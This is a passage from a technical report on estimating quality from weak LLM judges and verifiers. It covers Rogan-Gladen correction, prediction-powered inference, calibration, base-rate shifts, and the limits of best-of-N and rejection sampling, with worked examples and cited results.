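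Ravikumar blames the small number of labels, since only three of the labelled film titles were missing from the catalogue. The published error rates imply that the judge wrongly flagged one of the 40 labelled titles that were in the catalogue. That one mistake gives a false alarm rate of 2.5%, which is higher than the flag rates of three of the four models, so for those three the formula subtracts more flags than the judge raised. For toys, where the labels were more evenly divided, the correction gave plausible results. It changed the range across the four models from 49–61% to 44–65%, nearly doubling the spread, as expected with a J of about 0.56. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main results.

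Some researchers replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when a classifier reports a rate below its estimated FPR of 3.2%. But that FPR comes from three errors in 94 labelled cases, and the true FPR could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. Without an interval, a reported zero can therefore look much more certain than it is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the TPR and FPR into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, which finds the values that best fit the data within set limits. With a weak judge, the answer can depend heavily on those limits.

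### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen estimator ignores a useful piece of information, which is the share of valid candidates in the labelled sample. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses it. Suppose the example verifier passes 40% of a very large batch, and human raters label a random 100 of the candidates. They find 20 valid ones. By bad luck the verifier has made slightly more false acceptances than usual in this sample, accepting 17 of the valid candidates and 28 of the 80 invalid ones. The calculation has four steps:

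1. Find the pass rate for the whole batch, which is 40%.
2. Find the pass rate in the labelled sample, which is 45%, and the share that is really valid, which is 20%.
3. Subtract to find how much the verifier overstates quality in the sample, which is 25 points.
4. Subtract that overstatement from the pass rate for the whole batch, giving an estimate of 15%.

The same result comes from starting with the human estimate of 20% and adding the difference between the two pass rates, 40% − 45%. The difference is a clue that the sample may be better than the batch as a whole. With a weak judge, though, it is a poor clue, and a refinement known as PPI++ multiplies it by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. For a very large batch, the best weight is:

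weight = *b* × (1 − *b*) × J ÷ (pass rate × (1 − pass rate))

Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimator has the same form, with a weight of 1 ÷ J. The four estimates for this sample therefore differ only in how much weight they give to the verdicts:

| Method | Weight | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 20% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | about ⅓ | 18% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1 | 15% |
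| Rogan-Gladen | 1 ÷ J = 2 | 10% |

None of these methods is biased if the labelled sample is random and large enough, but a higher weight adds more of the sample's random error to the estimate. As J approaches zero, the Rogan-Gladen weight grows without limit, while the tuned weight shrinks to zero, leaving an estimate based only on the human labels.

Chen and colleagues, who compared these methods in their paper on efficient inference, proved that the tuned version has the lowest variance of the three corrections in large samples, and that the Rogan-Gladen estimator has the highest. For yes-or-no verdicts, no standard method can do better than the tuned version with the same data. With 400 random labels, unlimited verdicts and half of the candidates valid, the 95% margins are:

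| Judge right on each class | Human labels only | Rogan-Gladen | Plain prediction-powered | Tuned prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±4.9 | ±6.5 | ±4.4 | ±3.9 |
| 60% | ±4.9 | ±24 | ±6.2 | ±4.8 |
| 55% | ±4.9 | ±49 | ±6.6 | ±4.9 |

The tuned method prevents a weak judge from doing harm but can't make it useful. The judge that is right 55% of the time improves the margin by less than 1%.

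Chen and colleagues confirmed the ranking in simulations of 2,000 candidates, with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them. When the judge was right 60% of the time, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned ones. They then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other chatbots, labelling 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. Raw verdicts sometimes gave 90% intervals that never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it but were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they excluded very little. The tuned intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

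Those tuned intervals are no narrower than the ones human labels alone would give. With 41 to 49 labels, the standard formula gives a 90% interval 24 to 26 points wide. This lack of improvement is roughly what the theory predicts, because both judges discriminated poorly on these comparisons.

### When the labels come from another batch

Both forms of prediction-powered inference require the labelled sample to represent the batch they are estimating. Suppose researchers labelled candidates from an earlier batch, half of them valid. The example verifier passed 55% of that batch, so it overstated the valid share by 5 percentage points. It passes 40% of a new batch, in which 20% are valid. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 5 points and gives 35%. The tuned version stays closer to the earlier batch's 50% and gives 42%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the correct 20%, because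 it uses only the TPR and FPR, which haven't changed.

This is why Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In their simulations, the true base rate was 50% and the labelled sample's base rate varied from 25% to 75%. The estimator remained unbiased, while prediction-powered inference and the other methods they tested did not. Chen and colleagues leave changes in the base rate to future work.

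The advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, but they often change with problem difficulty and the system being judged. When errors depend on a known feature, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group of responses separately and then combining the results. But each group would need its own labels, and researchers would have to know which features matter.

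### Reusing one system's labels for another

Labels are expensive, so a team might label only its existing system's output and use the resulting error rates to correct the scores of a new system as well. The FPR then cancels from the comparison, and the corrected gap is simply the difference in pass rates divided by J. If the judge really has different error rates for the new system, the division enlarges the mistake. Fiedler derives the bias, which in the terms used here is:

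bias = [(change in TPR) × *b* + (change in FPR) × (1 − *b*)] ÷ J

The changes are the new system's rates minus the labelled system's, *b* is the new system's base rate, and J comes from the labelled system. The numerator is the same distortion that Li found in raw comparisons. In the previous section's example, a judge with a J of 0.1 put the better system 0.4 points behind because the judge's FPR differed between the two systems. The shared correction divides by J, so it would increase that gap to 4 points.

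Fiedler simulated two systems whose true accuracies differed by five points. In one set of simulations, the judge's J was 0.05 higher for the better system, and Fiedler lowered both values together. The Rogan-Gladen estimator with shared labels gave intervals that missed the true difference too often even at moderate values of J, and its bias grew as J fell. Using separate labels for each system removed much of the bias, but the estimates were very noisy. Tuned prediction-powered inference, which used labels from both systems, gave intervals with close to the intended coverage throughout.

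In the other set, Fiedler fixed J at 0.3 for one system and gradually raised it for the other. By the time the difference in J reached 0.3, comparing the systems with the shared correction gave more biased results than comparing their raw scores, and the intervals contained the truth less often.

The same thing happened with real data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 717 biology questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions as the labelled sample and tested the methods on the rest, where Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

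The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen, and Gemma 4 had 0.18 and 0.53. Most of the difference came from false rejections. Both judges accepted at least 97% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The table shows the estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

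| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, same number of labels as the shared method | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
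| Tuned prediction-powered, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

With shared labels, the correction increased the error from 17.5 to 37.8 points with Mistral Large and from 16.3 to 26.6 points with Gemma 4, and both intervals still excluded zero. The bias formula predicts the Gemma 4 result well. For Gemma 3, the TPR was 23 points lower and the FPR was 12 points higher, which gives a bias of about −28 points and an expected estimate of −23.

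Tuned prediction-powered inference identified the better model but overstated its lead by 9 or 10 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. The choice of which questions to label probably explains much of this. Gemma 3 seems to have led by about 13 points on the labelled questions, based on a calculation from the published error rates and their intervals. When judges are this weak, the tuned method's estimate stays close to the result on the labelled sample, so it reflected that lead.

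Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system before comparing them, and checking whether the difference is close to zero. In biology, this check would have clearly shown a problem, because the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero with both judges. On mathematics questions it would have missed the problem, because the intervals included zero. J was 0.40 and 0.52 with Mistral Large as the judge, and 0.64 and 0.67 with Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was actually ahead by 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Tuned prediction-powered inference put it less than one point behind, and its intervals included the true difference.

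A raw comparison can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large greatly overrated both models, but by nearly the same amount, so the raw difference of 2.5 points almost matched the true 2.6. The shared correction increased the difference to 12.6 points. Someone who saw only the comparison could not have known that the judge's J was below 0.2 for both models.

### Where the three papers agree

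Lee, Chen and Fiedler, with their colleagues, all reject the raw pass rate as an estimate of quality, and all three analyses need human labels to correct it. They also agree that a small J makes the Rogan-Gladen estimator unstable. They recommend different methods mainly because they assume different sources of labels:

| | Recommended method | Where the labels come from | What must stay the same |
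|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Rogan-Gladen | Possibly an older batch with a different base rate | The judge's TPR and FPR |
| Chen and colleagues | Tuned prediction-powered inference | A random sample of the batch being scored | Nothing beyond random sampling |
| Fiedler | Tuned prediction-powered inference, with a check of J for each system | Each system's own output | Each system's labelled and unlabelled output must be alike |

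The Rogan-Gladen estimator is most useful when there are no labels for the new batch, but without them nobody can check whether the judge's error rates have changed. If a team labels a random sample of the new batch to check, tuned prediction-powered inference can use those labels directly instead. Fiedler similarly notes that the need to check offsets part of the saving from sharing labels. A team has better grounds for reusing a judge's error rates once it has shown that they are stable across several systems.

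A small labelled sample and a weak judge can't support a firm conclusion, whatever correction method is used. Crayton corrected the scores for two prompts separately, which avoids the problem of shared error rates. Before the correction, the automatic scorer found 11.3 points more unsupported claims with a prompt that expressed confidence than with a neutral one. After it, the difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, and Crayton concluded that this difference could not support a headline result.

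### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Better statistics can't remove this limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that any unbiased method could gain from a judge, given a random labelled sample and unlimited verdicts. The answer depends on the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels, written ρ:

ρ² = J² × *b* × (1 − *b*) ÷ (pass rate × (1 − pass rate))

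Using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction ρ². For the example verifier at a base rate of 20%, ρ² is 0.25 × 0.16 ÷ 0.24, or 0.17, so a team that would have needed 600 human labels still needs 500. Tuned prediction-powered inference already reaches this limit, so another unbiased formula would not reduce the number further.

Their main theorem is that if a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the system it judges, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5, and using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by at most half.

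Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate, so it makes 100 mistakes. In the most helpful case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 100 correct ones. A rejected answer is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so people would still have to check the rejected answers to learn how many are wrong, and ρ² is 0.44. In the least helpful case, all 100 mistakes are false acceptances, so the judge accepts every answer. ρ² is then 0, and the judge saves no labels despite being 90% accurate.

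High agreement with human labels is therefore little reassurance. Dorner and colleagues show that it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge marks other models' answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and each model gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. Each model loses a point for every one of those extra correct answers, so the best model gets the lowest score and the ranking is exactly reversed. In a less extreme case on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate, but using its answers as the key scrambled the ranking of the top ten models.

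In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, using a judge almost never reduced the number of labels needed by more than half, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the system. On MMLU, the reduction was often much smaller. The exception was when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker. Although these models are old, the theorem applies equally to current ones because it depends only on how the judge's accuracy compares with the system's.

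The limit on how many labels a judge can save rises if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system being evaluated could in theory save up to three-quarters of the labels. Judging is most likely to be easier where a reliable check exists, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the same quantity, ρ², based on simulations. A judge is worth using with prediction-powered inference if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The example verifier would fall below 0.2 at a base rate of 20% and reach only 0.25 at a base rate of 50%. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

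Dorner and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 405B estimate the probability that each MMLU answer was correct, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Using probabilities consistently saved more labels than using verdicts, but it still saved less than half of the labels when Llama judged Claude 3.5, the stronger model.

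## Why a confidence score does not rescue a weak verifier

A confidence score can carry more information than a yes-or-no verdict, which is why Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities saved more labels than its verdicts did. But a developer who calibrates a weak verifier's scores and acts only on the confident ones may still be unable to choose between candidates. The verifier that scored every candidate at the base rate was perfectly calibrated, yet its scores were useless for telling the candidates apart.

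In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Gemma3-12B correctly answered 89.2% of the school science questions in ARC. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.509, where 0.5 is chance, so it gave almost no help in finding the wrong 11%. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

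*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) reviews studies in which the AUROC of models' confidence on factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct ones. That share fell below 5% only when AUROC reached 0.95.

### What rescaling changes

Developers usually calibrate scores by fitting a function to a labelled sample. *Temperature scaling* divides each score's log-odds by a constant. *Platt scaling* fits a slope and an offset. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases as the original score rises.

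If the verifier is weak, honest scores have to lie close to the base rate. Suppose again that 20% of candidates are valid, and replace each verdict with the share of candidates receiving it that are valid:

| Verifier | J | Calibrated score if accepted | Calibrated score if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| TPR 0.8, FPR 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% | 7% |
| TPR 0.55, FPR 0.45 | 0.1 | 23% | 17% |
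| Coin toss | 0 | 20% | 20% |

The scores of 23% and 17% are correct, and the user can tell from them that the verdicts mean little, but they don't make the verdicts more useful.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports that calibrating a Llama model's stated confidence required a temperature of 17.6, which shrinks a score of 0.98 to 0.56. All the rescaled scores lay between 0.44 and 0.56, so the model was in effect predicting the base rate every time.

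Temperature scaling pulls scores towards 0.5, which is a poor target when the base rate is far from 0.5. In *Provable Limits*, Gemma3-1B was highly confident on ARC but hardly better than chance. Temperature scaling cut its calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262 and could do little more, because it can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset, and it cut the error to 0.030.

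None of these methods moves a candidate above one that originally scored higher, as long as the fitted slope in Platt scaling is positive. A different threshold on the original scores could therefore select any group of candidates that a threshold accepts after rescaling. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) points out that temperature scaling affects where to put the threshold but never the ranking. *Self-Calibrating Language Models* reports small falls in AUROC after temperature and Platt scaling, and calls them an inherent drawback of recalibration. A single strictly increasing formula can't change AUROC, so the falls must have another cause, such as rounding or fitting different formulas to different parts of the data.

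Isotonic regression can create ties. Take the nine candidates from the first section, with valid ones at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and invalid ones at 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Isotonic regression gives the top two a score of 1, the middle four 0.5 and the bottom three 0. AUROC rises from 0.825 to 0.90, but only on the labels used for fitting, and only because some misordered pairs now count as ties. The scores still don't separate the two valid candidates in the middle four from the two invalid ones. In *Provable Limits*, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, leaving fewer possible thresholds.

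### Confidence that does not identify the doubtful cases

Even a weak verifier would be useful if its confidence showed which verdicts people should check. In Kim and colleagues' tests of software that detects made-up references, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 both had a median confidence of 0.95, whether they were right or wrong. Their average confidence was only 0.008 and 0.001 higher on correct verdicts, so no confidence threshold could be used to pick out the doubtful cases for people to check. Four smaller Qwen3 models also had a median confidence of 0.95, while flagging more than 95% of all references as fabricated.

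Other models' confidence was more useful. In the table, the first AUROC uses only the verdicts and is calculated as (J + 1) ÷ 2. The second is the published figure, which also uses confidence. The last two columns show the share of genuine references that each model flagged, before and after excluding the 10% of references it was least confident about.

| Model | AUROC, verdicts only | AUROC with confidence | Genuine references flagged | After setting aside 10% |
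|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 16% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 15% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 23% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 70% | 70% |

Confidence scores barely helped DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that most needed improvement. They noticeably reduced false accusations for the two Claude models, which were already the best at telling fabricated references from genuine ones.

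### Why a calibrated score goes wrong at a new base rate

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also well calibrated, with an error of 0.041, but Kim and colleagues measured this on a test set in which 54% of references were fabricated. Suppose a model correctly gives some references in the test set a 95% chance of being fabricated. If only 2% of references were fabricated, as at a real conference, the correct figure for the same references would be about 25%.

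The adjustment uses odds, so a score of 0.95 counts as 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

For the references, the adjusted odds are 19 × (0.0204 ÷ 1.18), or 0.33, which is a probability of 25%. If a score of 0.9 was calibrated at a base rate of 50%, a candidate with that score has a 69% chance of being valid at a base rate of 20%, 32% at 5% and 8% at 1%. The adjustment multiplies every candidate's odds by the same number, so it leaves the ranking unchanged.

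Adjusting confidence scores for a new base rate requires knowing that rate, which is often what people are using the verifier to find out. Estimating it from the verifier's own pass rate brings back the division by J that makes corrections so unstable. The adjustment also requires that scores be distributed as before among valid candidates and among invalid ones, with only the mix of the two changing.

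A stronger generator can break the second requirement because its mistakes are more convincing. In the earlier example, the verifier's FPR was 0.32 for the weaker generator and 0.83 for the stronger one. The weaker generator is right 30% of the time, and a calibrated score for its accepted answers would be 55%. Adjusting that score for the stronger generator's base rate of 70% raises it to 87%, but only 74% of the stronger generator's accepted answers are valid.

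### Controlling how many valid candidates are rejected

A calibrated score also doesn't control the false rejection rate, even if the base rate stays the same. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, give an example with only two possible scores. For 100,000 candidates, it comes to:

| Score | Candidates | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99,000 | 495 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
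| Total | 100,000 | 995 | about 1% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated. Someone who wants to lose no more than 1% of valid candidates might reject everything that scores 0.01 or less, but that loses 495 of the 995 valid candidates, or about 50%. The cut-off only limits the share of rejected candidates that are valid, which is 0.5% here. So many candidates score low that this small share includes half of the valid ones.

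Sadhuka and colleagues developed a method that does control this rate, for AI agents that work in steps. A verifier scores the agent's run after each step, and the aim is to stop failing runs early without stopping many successful ones. A simple cut-off is especially risky here because a successful run could fall below it at any step. The method works as follows:

1. Collect runs with known outcomes and divide them into two parts.
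2. On the first part, train a simple classifier for each step to estimate the chance of success from all the scores so far.
3. Multiply the estimated odds of failure by the base-rate odds of success. This removes the base rate and leaves a ratio, which shows how many times more likely these scores are in a failing run than in a successful one.
4. For each successful run in the second part, find the highest ratio it ever reached. Set a threshold that few of these runs exceeded, with a margin for the size of the sample.
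5. Stop a new run as soon as its ratio exceeds the threshold.

Because the threshold depends on the highest ratio in each successful run, the guarantee covers the whole run, however many steps it has. One test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and allowed the methods to stop at most 40% of successful runs:

| Method | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | J |
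|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, cut-off of 0.4 | 84% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Raw score, cut-off set from labelled runs | 36% | 12% | 0.24 |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% | 0.47 |

Setting the cut-off from labelled runs kept the raw score's false rejections within the limit but did not improve J. Calibrating the raw scores with isotonic regression did not keep false rejections within the chosen limits. E-valuator nearly doubled J by using the history of scores, which contained information that a cut-off on single scores does not use.

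The guarantee requires enough labelled successes. With the settings that Sadhuka and colleagues used, limiting false rejections to 10% requires at least 49 successful runs in the second part of the sample, and limiting them to 1% requires 765. With fewer successes than the chosen limit requires, the method never stops a run. If only 1% of runs succeed, finding 49 means labelling about 4,900 runs. Those successes must also resemble future ones, and they may not if the tasks get harder.

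The guarantee also covers only one kind of error, stopping successful runs. If successful and failing runs have the same distribution of scores, J is zero, and a test that stops 10% of the successful runs will stop only 10% of the failing ones. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) sets a threshold for the opposite error, to catch a chosen share of citations that do not support their claims. With a weak verifier, meeting that target also means flagging many good citations.

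### Why the winning candidate's score is too high

Every score reflects some real quality and some error, and the highest of many, which best-of-N selects, is likely to include a large error in its favour. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect in 2006 as the *optimizer's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives its size for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured result. If the measurements have no overall bias and follow a bell curve:

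average overstatement = (1 − reliability) × spread × κ

Reliability is the share of the variance in the measured results that comes from real differences. The spread is the standard deviation of the measured results, and κ is the average highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. With a spread of 10 points and a reliability of one half, the winner's result is too high by about 5 points for 4 draws, 9 for 16 and 12 for 64.

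A threshold adds to the bias. Suppose each change makes a system one point worse, the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point, and the system accepts a change only if its measured effect is positive. On average, the accepted changes appear to improve the system by about half a point.

Scores that are calibrated at every level give some protection. If the candidates were independent draws from one large pool, 90% of those scoring 0.9 would be valid, whether or not they were the highest in their group. But best-of-N draws all its candidates from the same problem, and a verifier's errors can differ between problems. Suppose that half of the problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems, 45% of candidates score 0.9, and all of those are valid. On hard ones, 5% score 0.9, and none of those is valid. Over all candidates, 90% of those scoring 0.9 are valid, so the score is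 calibrated. Best-of-N changes the mix:

| Candidates per problem | Easy problems with a candidate at 0.9 | Hard problems with a candidate at 0.9 | Winners scoring 0.9 that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 91% | 19% | 83% |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 56% | 64% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 96% | 51% |

With 64 candidates, nearly every hard problem produces a convincing wrong answer, and the winner's score is still 0.9.

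*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* measured how well verifiers' scores predicted whether the winning answer was correct. A small language model generated up to 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. One verifier, called Probe, scored each answer separately, using the language model's internal state at the end of the answer. The multi-sequence verifier (MSV) used the internal states for all the answers together and the share of solutions that agreed with each one. The study also tested a version of MSV that received one answer at a time, and a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to score reasoning steps. The table shows the *Brier score*, which is based on the squared difference between the score and the outcome, for winning answers on the MATH benchmark. Lower Brier scores are better. The published values appear to be on twice the usual scale, so the trend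 matters more than the level.

| Verifier | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.300 | 0.340 | 0.380 |
| MSV, one answer at a time | 0.332 | 0.382 | 0.442 |
| Separate 7-billion-parameter model | 0.328 | 0.316 | 0.320 |
| MSV, all answers together | 0.301 | 0.291 | 0.297 |

Probe's confidence in its winners became 27% less accurate by this measure between 4 and 64 candidates, even though Probe chose correct answers slightly more often. The accuracy of MSV's confidence stayed about the same. In the example of easy and hard problems, a verifier given all 64 candidates could use the fact that only a few scored 0.9 as evidence that the problem was hard.

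The separate model also judged each answer alone and did not get worse, so verifiers that work this way do not always show the effect. MSV did not always avoid it either. As the number of candidates grew from 4 to 64, its Brier score worsened from 0.348 to 0.410 on problems from the AMC12 competition and from 0.204 to 0.235 on the harder AIME.

An error guarantee for ordinary candidates doesn't automatically cover best-of-N winners. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) used labelled candidates to set a threshold that limited the share of accepted answers that were wrong, then applied it to winners. Although the guarantee no longer held in theory, the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 5.6% of repeated trials, mainly because the verifier usually accepted nothing. Setting the threshold on labelled winners restored the guarantee, but with 32 candidates per problem, the verifier then accepted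 at most 0.5% of winners in three of the four main tests.

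## Why picking the best of many candidates stops helping

A generator that is right 10% of the time will almost certainly be right at least once in 64 attempts, so developers often generate many candidates and let a verifier choose among them. With a weak verifier, the improvement stops after a few candidates, and sometimes generating more makes the chosen answer worse.

Best-of-N draws a fixed number of candidates, N, and submits the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Rejection sampling submits the first candidate that reaches a threshold, so the number of attempts can vary widely between problems. When the verifier only accepts or rejects, a common compromise is to draw N candidates and submit one at random from those it accepts, or nothing if it rejects them all.

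### Coverage and selection

*Coverage* is the chance that at least one of the N candidates is valid. For a single problem with base rate *b* and independent candidates:

coverage = 1 − (1 − *b*)^N

At a base rate of 10%, coverage (the chance that at least one candidate is valid) is 34% with four candidates, 81% with 16 and 99.9% with 64. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) points out that coverage is an upper limit for any method that only selects, because even a perfect verifier can't choose a valid candidate if there isn't one. To reach that limit, the system has to recognise a valid candidate whenever there is one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that few fields have a verifier that can do this reliably.

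*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed 10,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, reached 98%, but the accuracy of choosing the most common answer, known as *majority voting*, stayed near 43%. Majority voting needs no verifier, but it succeeds only if the generator's most common answer is correct, and drawing more samples only identifies that answer more reliably.

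Coverage also rises more slowly than the average solve rate would lead you to expect. Llama solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have given 96% coverage, but they gave only 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### The precision ceiling

Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and 10% of the candidates for a problem are valid. Each new candidate has a 9% chance of being valid and accepted, a 27% chance of being invalid and accepted, and a 64% chance of being rejected. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something. It doesn't change the odds that an accepted candidate is valid, which remain 9 to 27, a precision of 25%. Iyengar proves the exact formula for submitting a random accepted candidate:

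success = precision × (1 − (1 − pass rate)^N)

| Candidates | Coverage | Verifier accepts at least one | System submits a valid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36% | 9% |
| 2 | 19% | 59% | 15% |
| 4 | 34% | 83% | 21% |
| 8 | 57% | 97% | 24% |
| 16 | 81% | 99.9% | 25% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100% | 25% |

With 64 candidates, at least one is almost always valid, but the system submits an invalid one three times out of four. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) first stated this limit for repeated sampling with an imperfect verifier.

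Someone without labels would see only the third column, the pass rate per problem, which climbs to 100%. It would climb even on a problem the generator can never solve. With an FPR of 0.3, the verifier has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁶) of accepting at least one of 16 invalid candidates.

If the verifier's scores carry no information, J is 0 and AUROC is 0.5. Each of the N candidates is then equally likely to be picked, so the picked candidate is valid 10% of the time whether N is 2 or 2,000.

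Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the ceiling with verifiers of known quality, made by reversing a randomly chosen share of an accurate answer checker's verdicts. A small language model answered 512 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K benchmark 32 times each, and 20.9% of its answers were correct. The last column gives the results calculated from the formula, assuming all the questions were equally hard.

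| Verifier | J | Success with 32 candidates | If questions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdicts reversed | 1 | 77.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% reversed | 0.8 | 53.1% | 70% |
| 30% reversed | 0.4 | 28.7% | 38% |
| 50% reversed | 0 | 21.1% | 21% |

Even a verifier with a J of 0.8, higher than most of the LLM judges in this report, lost nearly half of the possible improvement. The measured results are lower than the formula's because precision falls steeply on hard questions. With 10% of verdicts reversed, precision is 90% on a question that the model gets right half the time, but 16% on one that it gets right 2% of the time. The average of these two precisions is well below the precision at the average base rate.

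Hou also tried a verifier that checked only whether an answer had the required format. It reached 21.3%, barely better than choosing at random. Majority voting, which uses no verifier, reached 45.5%, so on these questions it did better than a verifier with 30% of its verdicts reversed.

### Why the highest scores decide the limit

A verifier that gives scores can use a stricter threshold than one that only accepts or rejects, which can raise the ceiling. In *ROC-n-reroll* (ICLR 2026), Dorner and colleagues worked out how much the ceiling can rise. They proved that on any one problem, the success of both rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on the base rate and the verifier's ROC curve.

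For rejection sampling, success is the precision at the chosen threshold. Precision depends on TPR ÷ FPR, and raising the threshold moves the verifier along its curve towards the lower left corner, where both rates approach zero. Close to that corner, TPR ÷ FPR is the slope of the curve. The limit is therefore:

odds that the submitted candidate is valid = base-rate odds × slope at the origin

The slope tells us how many times more common the very highest scores are among valid candidates than among invalid ones. At a base rate of 10%, it gives these limits:

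| Slope at the origin | Highest possible success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 14% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 81 | 90% |
| Vertical | 100% |

The curve is vertical at the origin if some valid candidates score higher than every invalid one. A system can then keep drawing until it finds such a candidate.

Approaching the limit can take many candidates, because rejection sampling draws an average of 1 ÷ pass rate candidates for each one it accepts. If the slope is 20 and a strict threshold gives an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 2%, the verifier accepts 0.29% of candidates. The system then draws about 345 candidates for each answer it submits, and 31% of the submitted answers are still wrong.

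Best-of-N has the same limit, since with a very large N the winner always comes from the top of the score range. For smaller N, Dorner and colleagues give an exact formula:

success = 1 − (1 − *b*) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1

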